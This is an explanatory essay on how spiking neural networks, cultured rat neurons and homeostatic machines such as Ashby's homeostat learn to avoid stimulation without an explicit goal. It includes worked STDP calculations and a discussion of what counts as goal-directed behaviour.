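# Goal-directed behaviour without an explicit goal: learning by avoiding stimulation

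## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Stimulation avoidance is a change in a system's behaviour that reduces the external stimulation it receives, as when an animal learns to keep its paw off a hot plate. Much simpler systems can do this too. Networks of a hundred simulated nerve cells, and cultures of about as many living ones in a dish, can come to act in ways that switch off whatever is stimulating them, without being given a reward, an error signal or a target. These systems matter to the theory of agency because their behaviour looks directed at an end but they have no internal record of what that end is, whereas the two usually occur together. Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour is acting for a goal or only an elaborate reflex, meaning a response that a stimulus triggers in a fixed way, regardless of the response's consequences.

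### A robot among walls

Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017), in *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, simulated a round robot in a closed square arena twenty times as wide as the robot. The robot always moves forward unless it has hit a wall. Its two distance sensors point 45 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead and respond only to walls within 80 pixels (the robot is 50 pixels across). Each sensor stimulates ten neurons in a network of a hundred, more strongly as the wall gets nearer. Two other groups of ten neurons steer the robot. Each pulse from a neuron in the left group turns it 30 degrees left, and each pulse from the right group turns it 30 degrees right.

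The connections in the network start with random strengths, and the robot's turns don't help it avoid the walls. After 1,000 simulated seconds, it spends 43% of its time within sensor range of a wall, compared with 64% for a robot whose network receives constant stimulation wherever it goes. No part of the network holds a map of the arena, a list of good moves or a score. Some neurons fire more when a wall is close, but their pulses have the same kind of effect on the rest of the network as any others.

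A neuron has a voltage across its membrane, which input raises or lowers. When the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires, producing a brief electrical pulse called a spike, and the voltage drops back. The spike affects other neurons through connections, each with a weight that determines how strongly the sending neuron's spike acts on the receiving one. Excitatory neurons have positive weights, so their spikes raise the voltage of the neurons they connect to, while inhibitory neurons have negative weights and lower it. The robot's network has 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, which is close to the ratio in real cortex.

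In its basic form, the input to a neuron $b$ at any moment is a sum:

$$I_b = \sum_a w_{ab} f_a + e_b + m_b$$

Here $w_{ab}$ is the weight of the connection from neuron $a$ to neuron $b$, and $f_a$ is 1 if $a$ is spiking and 0 otherwise. The term $e_b$ is stimulation from outside, and $m_b$ is random noise. (For the robot, Sinapayen and colleagues also briefly weakened the effect of neurons that spike too often. This keeps the network from bursting, which is when most of the neurons fire nearly at once.) The sensors act on the network only through $e_b$, so stimulation from a wall is just another quantity in the sum, with nothing to mark it as bad.

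Such a network learns by changing its weights. Here, only the connections between excitatory neurons change, following a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). If two connected neurons fire within about 20 milliseconds of each other, the connection grows stronger when the sending neuron fires first and weaker when the receiving neuron fires first. The rule is local, meaning that each connection changes according to only the spike times of the two neurons it joins. The robot's escape from a wall therefore affects a connection only by changing when those neurons fire.

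### Closed loops, open loops and yoked controls

That exception depends on how the robot and its surroundings fit together. In a closed loop, a system's actions change the stimulation it receives next. When the robot steers, its distance from the wall changes, and so does the input from its sensors. Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2019), in *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents*, reduce the arrangement to a robot on a line. Stimulation begins when the robot reaches a wall at the end and stops when it turns round. They call the property that matters here controllability, which means that the network must have some pattern of output that can act on the source of its input.

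In an open loop, stimulation arrives regardless of what the system does. Experimenters can set up an open loop for comparison in several ways, and each fails to rule out a different explanation. Constant stimulation, the comparison behind the 64% figure, gives the network far more input than the closed loop does, so the amount of input might explain a difference in behaviour. Sinapayen and colleagues therefore also tested open-loop robots that received the same average amount of stimulation as the closed-loop ones, and these open-loop robots stayed near walls more than 80% of the time. This comparison controls for the amount of stimulation but not its timing. In *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020), Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues, who worked with both cultured and simulated neurons, kept the open-loop stimulation intermittent but let it stop at random moments.

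A yoked control is stricter than any of these. It is a subject that receives the same stimulation as a learner at the same moments but cannot influence it. Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, describe the standard version, in which experimenters cut the spinal cords of pairs of rats so that the brain plays no part. A "master" rat receives a shock to one hind leg whenever the leg hangs down, and the shock ends when the leg lifts. Its yoked partner receives each shock at the same time and for the same duration, regardless of its own leg's position. The two rats therefore differ only in whether the shock depends on what the leg does.

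Even this design can mislead. Suppose each leg only jerks up when shocked and then sinks at an uneven pace. The master's leg gets a shock as soon as it comes down, so it never stays down for long. The partner's leg may come down first and stay there until the master's leg falls too. The master's leg then spends less time down, although neither leg has learned anything. Critics raised this objection against early spinal experiments, and Grau and colleagues accept it. They measure how long each lift lasts instead of total time down, because a leg that only jerks would not stay up longer as training went on.

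### Reward, punishment and negative reinforcement

The terms for learning from consequences come from animal psychology. Reinforcement makes an action more frequent, and punishment makes it less frequent. In negative reinforcement, an action becomes more frequent because it ends or prevents something. In everyday speech, people often confuse negative reinforcement with punishment.

*Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) sorts the aversive cases by comparing $p(O \mid R)$, the chance of the unpleasant outcome if the subject responds, with $p(O \mid \text{no } R)$, the chance if it does not. The response must raise the chance of the outcome for punishment and lower it for negative reinforcement. If the two probabilities are equal, the subject can learn which signals precede the outcome but nothing about its own action.

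| Arrangement | What the action does | What happens to the action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | brings on a welcome event | becomes more frequent |
| Punishment | brings on an unwelcome event | becomes less frequent |
| Escape (negative reinforcement) | ends an unwelcome event already under way | becomes more frequent |
| Active avoidance (negative reinforcement) | prevents an unwelcome event | becomes more frequent |
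| No contingency | makes no difference to the event | no learning about the action |

By these definitions, much of what is called stimulation avoidance is escape, because the sensors are already stimulating the network when the robot turns. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* (Abramson and Levin, 2021) describes the usual laboratory procedure for avoidance, in which a cue comes before a shock and a response to the cue cancels or postpones the shock. Sinapayen and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction, calling networks that respond after stimulation has begun "reactive" and reserving "proactive" for agents that act on a prediction. The robot's situation also includes something like punishment, since turning towards a wall starts the stimulation. In a corner, the same turn can take the robot away from one wall and into another, which makes the consequences of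 turning unreliable.

In this literature, an event is called "unwelcome" because of its effect on behaviour. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues do not count a weak shock as a punisher if the animal detects it but carries on as before. By the same standard, stimulation is a negative reinforcer for the robot's network if the actions that end it become more frequent, whether or not the network feels anything. The label only describes the learning, so an explanation has to come from the mechanism, in this case STDP and the closed loop.

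Abramson and Levin also point out that escape can be seen as a kind of reward learning, with "shock free time" as the reward. Similarly, if we define the robot's reward as minus the stimulation it receives, its improvement looks like the pursuit of that reward. But anyone can write such a formula for any system whose stimulation falls, so the formula doesn't show that the system contains the quantity and uses it.

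### Where the goal sits

An explicit goal is a reward, an error or a target value that the learner represents and uses to guide its learning. Some spiking networks have one, in the form of a reward signal that is patterned on the brain's dopamine system and sent to the whole network. Sinapayen and colleagues contrast their own work with these models. An experimenter can test for an explicit goal by changing what triggers the reward signal while leaving the surroundings the same. If the network has such a goal, it should then learn something else.

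A goal may also be in the apparatus, in the rule that decides when stimulation stops. Masumori and colleagues connected cultured rat neurons to a virtual robot that moved towards a wall. They picked ten output neurons, and if more than five of them fired within a set window after a stimulus, the robot turned 180 degrees and the stimulation stopped. These neurons had no link to turning until the experimenters connected them to it. The choice of neurons, the threshold and the window together define success, and none of them is part of the culture.

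In the arena, the corresponding choice is the wiring of the sensors. If the sensors instead stimulated the network in open space and stopped near walls, the same network with the same timing rule should, in principle, learn to stay near walls. "Stay away from walls" would become "stay near walls" without any change inside the learner, which is good reason to place that goal in the apparatus. In both arenas, though, the network would end up with less stimulation. That tendency belongs to the network and its learning rule, even though no stored value represents it, and it is the strongest candidate for a goal of the network's own.

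Finally, a goal may exist only in an observer's description. "The robot avoids walls", "the robot likes the middle of the arena" and "the network reduces its input" can all describe the same path, and switching between them changes nothing in the robot. Researchers easily slip into the richer descriptions. Masumori and colleagues write that their cultures "tried to learn" an action, but their evidence is firing rates and reaction times. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, complain that robots often pass for agents only because their parts hold together as one moving thing and the whole meets a standard of performance that an observer or designer finds useful.

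One system can have goals in more than one of these places. A homing torpedo, for example, contains a target-seeking mechanism, its builders chose the target, and observers describe it as hunting a ship.

### Three senses of "goal-directed"

In the broadest sense, behaviour is goal-directed if it reaches the same end state from different starting points and after disturbance. This idea is usually traced to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943). The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict the path of enemy aircraft. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, treats the essay as central to the founding of cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and living things.

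The essay defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". For Rosenblueth and colleagues, a goal is a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock is not purposeful in this sense because, although somebody designed it for a purpose, its movement is not directed towards a final condition. A gun is not purposeful either, because it can be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because it uses negative feedback, in which the gap between its position and the target's controls what it does next. The mention of varied starting points came from the biologist E. S. Russell, whose list of the marks of goal-directed activity appears in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*. His list included reaching the same goal "from different beginnings", persisting until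 the goal is reached, and then stopping.

The wall-avoiding robot fits the 1943 definition awkwardly. Its sensor input grows as it nears a wall, much as an error signal would. But the robot never arrives at a destination, so the definition applies only if being "away from walls" counts as a final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues also classified behaviour by inputs and outputs alone, ignoring internal structure. Their scheme can therefore be used to distinguish a torpedo from a clock, but not a target stored in the learner from one that the surroundings impose.

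Psychologists who study animal learning use "goal-directed" in a narrower sense, for an action controlled by knowledge of its outcome. Under the working test in *Hierarchical Action Control*, the action must change both when its link to the outcome changes and when the outcome's value changes. Experimenters check the second condition by devaluing the outcome.

In the third sense, common among philosophers of biology, the term applies only to action that is subject to the system's own norms, not ones assigned by someone else. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama ground such norms in self-maintenance. A heart can pump badly, not just differently, because the rest of the body needs its pumping to stay alive, and the heart needs the body in turn. The simulated robot's network does not depend on avoiding the walls in this way, since it runs for its full 1,000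 seconds however often the robot hits them.

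## How a local timing rule can produce avoidance: the mathematics

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity has no term for stimulation, so if it produces avoidance, it must do so through the environment's effect on spike timing. This can be shown with a single connection from an input neuron, which receives the stimulus, to an output neuron, whose firing acts on the environment.

### The rule and a worked example

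Masumori and colleagues write the change in a connection's weight as

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\tau_+}\right)^{\Delta t} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\[2ex] -A_-\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\tau_-}\right)^{|\Delta t|} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

$\Delta t$ is the number of milliseconds from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's, and is positive when the sender fires first. $A_+$ and $A_-$ set the largest change, and $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ set how slowly the effect fades as the gap grows. With $\tau_+ = 20$, each extra millisecond shrinks the gain by 5%, so about 36% of the full effect is left at a gap of 20 milliseconds.

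In the wall-avoiding robot, the rule's strengthening and weakening were symmetric. Masumori and colleagues also tried versions in which weakening outweighed strengthening. The example below uses the version that best separated inputs the network could control from inputs it could not: $A_+ = 1$, $\tau_+ = 20$, $A_- = 1.1$ and $\tau_- = 24$.

Suppose the stimulus is a train of pulses 10 milliseconds apart, and each pulse makes the input neuron fire immediately. The formula covers a single pair of spikes, so we also have to choose which pairs to count. The simplest choice is to pair each output spike with the nearest input spike before it and the nearest one after it.

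When the output neuron fires 5 milliseconds after a pulse, the connection gains $0.95^5 = 0.774$. If the output spike stops the stimulus, no further pulse arrives and the connection keeps this gain. If the next pulse comes anyway, the input neuron fires 5 milliseconds after the output neuron, and the connection loses $1.1 \times (23/24)^5 = 0.889$, for a net change of −0.115.

| Output spike | Gain | Loss | Net change |
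|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms after a pulse, and stops the stimulus | 0.774 | 0 | +0.774 |
| 5 ms after a pulse, but the next pulse comes anyway | 0.774 | 0.889 | −0.115 |
| With no pulse before it, and starts a stimulus 5 ms later | 0 | 0.889 | −0.889 |
| 2 ms after a pulse, but the next pulse comes anyway | 0.903 | 0.783 | +0.120 |

The gain of 0.774 is the same whether or not the stimulus stops. Removing the stimulus only prevents the next pulse from weakening the connection.

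An act can strengthen the connection behind it, on average, even if it usually fails to stop the stimulus. If an output spike 5 milliseconds after a pulse stops the stimulus with probability $p$, the average weight change is $0.774 - 0.889(1-p)$, which is positive whenever $p$ is above about 0.13, so one success in seven is enough. Learning also takes many repetitions. In the simulations of Masumori and colleagues, weights start between 0 and 5 and cannot exceed 20, so a connection that starts at 2.5 needs 23 successful escapes, each adding 0.774, to reach the ceiling.

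### Three routes to avoidance

The top row of the table shows how the rule strengthens acts that end stimulation. In a preprint of the robot paper, Sinapayen and colleagues describe the necessary condition as "input last fired just before output". They note that it depends on a short delay between the arrival of stimulation and the input neuron's spike. Without the delay, a continuously stimulated input neuron would have no gap between spikes in which the output neuron could fire and prevent the next input spike.

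The same logic applies to a chain of neurons. When Sinapayen and colleagues connected an input, an output and an intermediate neuron to one another, the direct connection from input to output grew fastest, because it made the output neuron fire before activity could arrive through the intermediate neuron. When they held the direct connection at zero, the path through the intermediate neuron grew instead.

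The route that weakens acts that start stimulation does not remove their original cause. Suppose random noise makes the output neuron fire, and that spike switches on a stimulus. The input neuron fires second, so the connection from input to output loses 0.889. Weakening this connection stops the stimulus from making the output neuron fire again, which breaks a loop in which the act and the stimulus keep setting each other off. But the connection did not cause the first output spike, so weakening it does not affect the noise, or any other neuron that triggered the act.

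To make an act rarer in general, the stimulus has to reach the neurons that drive it. Sinapayen and colleagues set up one of their larger simulations this way. Whenever a neuron in an unwanted output group fired, they stimulated all the other excitatory neurons in the network for 10 milliseconds, so that the connections into that group would weaken together.

Input suppression occurs when the network cannot control the stimulus. In an open loop the next pulse always comes, so the connection in the example loses 0.115 each time the output neuron fires midway between pulses. A connection that starts at 2.5 falls to zero after 22 such spikes. The stimulus continues, but it no longer drives the output neuron. Only the other two routes can reduce the stimulation itself.

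This route depends closely on timing. With pulses 10 milliseconds apart, the open-loop change is +0.120 if the output neuron fires 2 milliseconds after a pulse, so the connection grows. The change switches sign at a delay of about 3.5 milliseconds. At a 2-millisecond delay, the connection still gains more when the spike stops the stimulus (0.903) than when it doesn't (0.120), but an uncontrollable input would gradually get stronger. The result also depends on which spike pairs are counted. If the pulses have been running for a while and every pair counts, not just the nearest, the open-loop change at a 2-millisecond delay is almost exactly zero.

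Input suppression also requires the weakening half of the rule to be larger than the strengthening half. With matching halves ($A = 1$ and $\tau = 20$ on both sides), an output spike midway between pulses leaves the connection unchanged, and one 2 milliseconds after a pulse adds 0.239. A strongly stimulated neuron tends to make others fire soon after it, so its outgoing connections grow by default. In simulations with matching halves, Masumori and colleagues found that connections from the stimulated neurons strengthened whether or not the network could stop the stimulus, so this growth alone is not evidence that a network has learned to escape.

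A network can also cancel a stimulus it cannot stop, if another signal comes before it. Masumori, Ikegami and Sinapayen (2019), in *Predictive Coding as Stimulus Avoidance in Spiking Neural Networks*, used the rule with matching halves, $A = 0.1$ and $\tau = 20$, and let the connections to and from inhibitory neurons change as well. They reversed the rule for connections from inhibitory neurons, so that inhibition strengthens when the inhibitory neuron fires first. One neuron received a signal, and another received a second stimulus 10 milliseconds later. If an inhibitory neuron fires 3 milliseconds after the signal, its connection from the signal neuron gains 0.086. Because it fires 7 milliseconds before the second neuron, its inhibition of that neuron also strengthens, by 0.070. With repetition, the inhibitory neuron comes to silence the second neuron just as its stimulus arrives. They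 left 300 milliseconds between sequences, a gap at which the rule has practically no effect, so the network could not link separate sequences. They count the silencing as avoidance by prediction, although the second stimulus still arrives every time.

### How much weakening, and how often

When two neurons fire independently, every gap between their spikes is about equally likely, so the direction of change depends on which half of the rule has the larger area. With the values above, the area, roughly $A \times \tau$, is 20 for strengthening and 26.4 for weakening, so a connection between unrelated neurons tends to shrink. In the pulse example, an output spike at a random point in the 10-millisecond gap changes the connection by −0.11 on average.

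Masumori and colleagues varied the height and width of the weakening half to see when a network would strengthen controllable inputs and suppress uncontrollable ones. It did so when the weakening area was larger than the strengthening area, but not much larger. One successful setting, $A_- = 0.95$ and $\tau_- = 28$, has a lower peak than the strengthening half and a longer tail, much like the curves physiologists have measured in living tissue. With $A_- = 1.4$ and $\tau_- = 30$, the weakening area is 42, and nearly all the weights from the input neurons fell to almost zero even in the closed loop. Part of the reason is that, at a 5-millisecond delay, the chance of success an act needs rises from 13% with the first setting to 35% with the second, and a network with random connections will seldom stop the stimulus that often.

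The pulses must also come often enough for an output spike to fall within reach of both the pulse before it and the pulse after it. For two neurons, Masumori and colleagues put the minimum frequency for input suppression at about

$$\frac{1000}{\tau_+ + \tau_-} \text{ Hz,}$$

which is 23 pulses a second for the values used here. They stimulated their simulated networks at 100 Hz, well above the minimum. But they stimulated their cultured neurons at only 1 Hz, and the cultures still responded less and less to stimuli that they could not stop. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency and suggest that the condition needs changing for larger networks.

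At 1 Hz, an output spike 20 milliseconds after a pulse strengthens the connection by 0.358. The next pulse arrives 980 milliseconds later and weakens it by practically nothing. The connection would weaken only if the output neuron fired more than about 450 milliseconds after the pulse, and Masumori and colleagues counted a culture's response over only the first 200 milliseconds. Output spikes at random times would still weaken the connection slightly, by about 0.006 each, but cancelling one prompt response would take more than fifty of them.

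The same arithmetic raises a problem for escape learning that Masumori and colleagues do not discuss. At 1 Hz, the connection gains 0.358 whether the stimulus stops or continues, because the next pulse comes too late to have any effect. The rule therefore gives a learner and its yoked partner the same change for the same spikes. If timing-dependent plasticity explains why slowly stimulated cultures learn, something must carry the effect of one pulse across most of a second to the next. Activity circulating in the network or a slower form of plasticity might do this, but the two-neuron calculation includes neither.

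### Nothing adds up the stimulation

Sinapayen and colleagues predict that networks will move, as far as they can, towards states that cause less external stimulation. The equation does not include total stimulation as a quantity to be minimised. The change in a connection depends on the spike times of two neurons, so a strong pulse and a weak one have the same effect on it if they produce the same spikes. To reduce total stimulation directly, a network would need some estimate of how each weight affects future input, but the only information about the surroundings that reaches the connection is whether, and when, the input neuron fires again.

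The rule can therefore increase stimulation. Suppose an output spike stops a weak stimulus at once but switches on one ten times as strong 100 milliseconds later. The connection gains 0.774 from the escape and loses 0.016 from the stronger stimulus, a net gain of 0.758. With repetition, the network would get better at bringing on the stronger stimulus. An agent that compared the total stimulation with and without the act would stop, but this network has no way to make that comparison. The rule tends to produce avoidance when an act's effects on stimulation are immediate and lasting.

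### Where the rule fails

The simplest way for the rule to fail is for the stimulus to stop too late. Suppose pulses arrive at 100 Hz, the output neuron fires 5 milliseconds after one of them, and the stimulus stops 12 milliseconds after that. Another pulse arrives before the stimulus stops, and the connection loses 0.115, exactly as if the act had failed. To avoid this, the stimulus would have to stop within 5 milliseconds of the neuron firing. Physical machinery is often slower. The wheeled robot that Masumori and colleagues connected to cultured neurons updated its wheel speeds only every 100 milliseconds. Slower pulses leave more time for the stimulus to stop, but they also reduce the loss from a failed act, until success and failure have almost the same effect on the connection.

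Bursts cause a different problem. If most of the network fires within a few milliseconds, a neuron that did not contribute to the output may still fire 5 milliseconds before it, and its connection gains the same 0.774 as the connection of a neuron that did. Sinapayen and colleagues argue that this makes it impossible to separate one neuron's contribution from another's. If the burst includes the output neurons, it also stops the stimulus, which strengthens the connections that helped spread the burst. The network then meets the experimenter's criterion by firing everywhere. This is why Sinapayen and colleagues say that learning by stimulation avoidance requires both a causal link from the network's activity to its stimulation and a way to suppress bursts. In some simulations they suppressed bursts by adding noise and removing connections, instead of using the brief weakening used for the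 robot. Masumori and colleagues name only the timing rule and the closed loop as conditions, and say that careful tuning can replace the brief weakening.

The rule also fails when an act has different effects in different places. Suppose the same turn ends stimulation in some positions, where the connection gains 0.774, and starts it in others, where the connection loses 0.889. The connection grows only if the turn helps in more than about 53% of cases. At an even split it shrinks, and the network loses a response that would have worked half the time. A single weight cannot store a different response for each position, so the network can learn the difference only if the two positions activate different neurons. Sinapayen and colleagues suspect that corners partly explain why their robot's time near walls never fell much below 40%.

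The network can learn the act only after noise or existing connections have produced it by chance. If the output neuron never fires while the stimulus is on, there is no gain to preserve.

### The stimulus regulation principle

An older theory explains the same kind of learning without referring to the order of spikes. In 2001, Shahaf and Marom reported training cultures of rat cortical neurons by stimulating them until a chosen response appeared and then stopping. They set out their explanation, the stimulus regulation principle, the following year in *Development, learning and memory in large random networks of cortical neurons* (2002). According to this principle, stimulation makes the network change its connections and so try new configurations, and removing the stimulation leaves it in the configuration it has reached. Because stimulation stops when the chosen response appears, the network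 should tend to keep the configuration that produced it. Sinapayen and colleagues trace the idea to the mid-century psychologists Clark Hull and Edwin Guthrie. The theory needs no separate reward system. *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks* (le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten, 2010) explains that removing the stimulus counts as a reward here only in the sense that it keeps the network from forming new associations.

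Sinapayen and colleagues object that if removal preserves a successful configuration, one success should be enough, yet cultures need many cycles of training. A success may be luck, however, which weakens this objection. In le Feber and colleagues' version of the procedure, stimulation stopped once the chosen electrode had responded to at least two of the last ten stimuli. They picked electrodes that initially responded to about one stimulus in ten. Such an electrode will pass the test in about 26% of ten-stimulus runs without any learning. The first few removals could therefore easily preserve configurations no better than the initial one.

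Their other objection is harder to answer. Each new cycle begins with more stimulation, which should alter the good configuration that the last cycle preserved. If removing the stimulation only halts change, the hundredth stimulus reaches the network in the same state as if all hundred had come without a break, because the pauses only delay the changes. The next cycle may start well, since the network has stayed in a configuration that just worked, but further stimulation can still change that configuration. The network would therefore keep reaching good configurations and losing them. In half of their training experiments, le Feber and colleagues did see performance get worse again at around the twentieth cycle, but it then recovered and stayed good, which halting alone doesn't explain.

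Le Feber and colleagues suggest a possible fix, in which a network settles into a balance between its connections and its activity. Ordinary stimulation pushes the network to the nearest balance that can accommodate the new input, while stimulation that depends on the network's responses can push it to a more distant one. If some configurations are stable even under stimulation, a network could reach one and stay there. In their cultures, slow stimulation did change the connections, and the closed-loop procedure changed them about twice as much as stimulation at randomly chosen electrodes. This supports the claim that stimulation drives change, but it doesn't show that the changes were useful, and le Feber and colleagues call them uncontrolled.

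Sinapayen and colleagues also cite their robot as evidence against the principle. More sensitive sensors improved its learning only up to a point. The researchers think a theory based on the intensity of stimulation should predict steady improvement. That prediction is doubtful, because if stimulation drives a search through configurations, too much of it could push the network past the good ones.

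Masumori and colleagues also object that the principle describes what whole networks do without giving a mechanism. But that may be the right level of description for cultures. Eytan (2011), in *Representation and Learning in Neuronal Networks*, reviewed attempts to alter the connections of cultured networks and found no simple network-level rule like the timing rule for single connections. More intense stimulation seemed to produce larger changes, but their direction was difficult to predict. The principle also has an advantage at 1 Hz because it does not depend on two spikes falling within a few dozen milliseconds of each other.

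The theories are closer than the dispute suggests. Under the stimulus regulation principle, removing a stimulus strengthens nothing, and the same is true in the worked example, where removal only prevents a loss. Timing-dependent plasticity could even be how stimulation changes the connections. The theories differ on whether those changes have a direction. Under the timing rule, the order of spikes determines which connections grow and which shrink, whereas under the stimulus regulation principle the changes are a search that stops when an action removes the stimulus.

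An experiment could separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of stimulation by keeping the number and strength of pulses the same and changing only when they arrive. Suppose one group of networks receives a pulse 5 milliseconds after every output spike, and another receives the same pulse after 200 milliseconds. The timing rule predicts a loss of 0.889 per spike in the first group and almost no loss in the second. If only the amount of stimulation matters, the two groups should change equally.

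## Theories that derive purpose from keeping inputs or internal states steady

The idea of a search that stops when the disturbance stops is much older than the experiments on cultured neurons. In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby based a theory of learning on it and built a machine to demonstrate it. Later theorists kept his view that learning holds something steady but disagreed about what that is. Their proposals include bodily quantities, the activity of neurons, a sensor that should stay silent, and the fit between what an organism senses and what it expects. The choice determines where the goal is located and whether the theory predicts that a successful learner will end up staying somewhere dark.

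### Ashby's homeostat

The standard problem in Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) is a kitten meeting a fire. At first the kitten may walk almost into the flames, spit at them or try to sniff them. Later it sits where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. Ashby wanted to explain this improvement without assuming that some part of the brain already knows which behaviour is better.

He also saw that no single connection in the brain is right or wrong by itself. If an engine driver moves to the other side of the cab, the arm movement that used to close the throttle now opens it. The right arm movement at a red light therefore depends on how everything else is arranged, and a neuron has no access to most of that information.

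Ashby's solution was a principle he called ultrastability. It depends on what he called essential variables, which Williams (2006), in *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks*, describes as quantities that must stay within limits for an animal to remain alive. Body temperature is an example. An ultrastable system works as follows:

1. The system acts on its surroundings and they act back on it, while its internal connections stay fixed.
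2. As long as the essential variables stay within their limits, nothing inside changes.
3. When a variable crosses a limit, some connections jump to new values, regardless of whether the new values are likely to help.
4. If the variable returns within its limits, the jumping stops and the system keeps its current connections. If not, the connections jump again.

Ashby's homeostat is a machine with four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit sends out a current proportional to its magnet's angle from the centre, and this current pushes on all four magnets. Settings at the inputs determine the strength and direction of each push. With some settings, the magnets come to rest at the centre and return there after a nudge. With others, the pushes amplify a small displacement, and the magnets swing outwards faster and faster.

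When a magnet swings past about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a rotary switch steps that unit through new settings until the magnet comes back. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four switches offer $25^4 = 390{,}625$ combinations. Ashby took the values for these settings from a published table of random numbers.

In one test, he connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection by hand, so that the magnet ran away from the centre. The first new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, the switch passed through three settings that failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. In another test, he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, which he had not thought of when he built the machine. The units became unstable, then changed settings until they were stable again. When he lifted the fibre off, the magnets became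 unstable under the new settings.

An ordinary automatic pilot, by contrast, keeps an aircraft level only if someone has connected it to the wing controls the right way round. If it is connected backwards, it will make every roll worse until the aircraft crashes. In principle, a homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but it would start trying other settings once the roll passed the limit.

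Ashby applied the same reasoning to a case of stimulation avoidance. The psychologist O. H. Mowrer put rats in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that stopped the shocks. A rat would jump, run, squeal and bite the floor until it happened to press the pedal. After ten trials, it usually went straight to the pedal when the shock began. On Ashby's account, the shock raises brain activity past a limit, and connections in the brain change until the shock produces a movement that ends it.

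Ultrastability is close to the stimulus regulation principle, but its limit provides an answer to the objection that renewed stimulation should undo what the network has learned. In an ultrastable system, stimulation changes nothing until it pushes a variable past its limit. A rat that presses the pedal promptly could end the shock before that happens, and so keep the connections that made it press. The same explanation would work for cultured networks only if a few stimuli left the connections unchanged and a long run of stimuli changed them.

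A blind search can also be slow. The system needs about ten tries on average if one setting in ten is stable, but about a thousand if ten units must all be right at once and each has an even chance. Williams built a computer version of the homeostat and found that networks of 10 or 20 units were less likely to settle than networks of four when only the connection strengths could change. Ultrastability also fails if the system cannot produce a solution. In one four-unit network, three units settled, but the fourth unit's connections kept changing indefinitely because no input could bring its output into the permitted range.

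The limits on the homeostat's essential variables act as its goal. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* notes that one can read the machine's essential values as "a homeostatic state, goal or ideal". The relay that closes at 45 degrees is part of the learner and controls when it changes, so it fits the definition of an explicit goal, but only barely, because it detects that a magnet has moved too far without giving the switch any information about which setting would help. Ashby chose the 45-degree limit. He points out that an animal has to begin rewiring before an essential variable reaches a fatal value, so evolution would have to set the limits short of the fatal values.

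### A robot whose neurons regulate their own activity

Essential variables can be the activity of individual neurons rather than bodily quantities, as in Di Paolo's (2000) *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*. His simulated robot had a round body, two light sensors set well apart and a small neural network that steered it. Each connection in the network could change only when the receiving neuron's activity went out of bounds.

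Di Paolo produced the networks by artificial evolution, which scores many networks, keeps the better ones, and varies them to make the next generation. Networks scored higher for approaching a series of lights and for keeping their neurons' activity within bounds. Evolution also set the rule for how each connection would change if its neuron went out of bounds. According to Williams's review, Di Paolo then tested the evolved networks on several hundred more lights and kept only those that went on working.

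Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, so a robot that had turned towards the light now turned away from it. In most cases this also pushed neurons out of bounds, so connections began to change. After a long period of failure, about half of the stable networks approached lights again. Recovery time grew roughly in proportion to how late in a robot's life he swapped the sensors. Robots also adapted to other disturbances, such as making one sensor or motor more sensitive than its partner.

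The explanation is the same as for the homeostat. If approaching lights gives the neurons input that keeps their activity within bounds, and failing to approach them does not, the connections will keep changing until the robot approaches lights again. No part of the network has to detect that the robot is going the wrong way.

Williams doubts that the recovery was as impressive as it looks. Before the swap, the robots used both sensors and moved smoothly towards the light. Afterwards, the recovered robots approached in loops. This movement works with only one sensor, so it isn't clear that the robots learned to reverse left and right. Balaam rebuilt the study and found that fewer than half of the networks recovered. He also found that almost 10% of random networks of the same size approached lights without any evolution or learning.

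If every rewiring independently had that 10% chance of making a robot approach lights, about half of the robots would do so at least once within seven rewirings ($1 - 0.9^7 = 0.52$). Chance could therefore explain how a robot finds the behaviour, but not why it keeps it. If approaching lights had nothing to do with the neurons' bounds, the connections would keep changing and the robot would lose the behaviour. So the experiment is better evidence that the stopping condition works than that the search is skilful.

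The link between the bounds and the light is also fragile, because a neuron's activity has no inherent connection to light and could stay within bounds while the robot sits still. Di Paolo's scoring created the link by rewarding the same networks for both staying within bounds and approaching the light. *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties* (Stolting and Beer, 2025) examines the general problem. Real neurons adjust their membranes and connections to keep their average activity moderate, but a circuit that controls behaviour usually has to meet stricter requirements. Many firing patterns have the same average, and only some may produce useful movement.

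Williams adds that Di Paolo's networks adjust their connections differently from real brains. Biological neurons tend to scale their incoming connections down when they fire too much and up when they fire too little, over hours or days. Di Paolo's networks used Hebbian rules, which change a connection according to the joint activity of the two neurons it joins. These rules can keep strengthening or weakening a connection, so they don't reliably bring a neuron's activity back within bounds.

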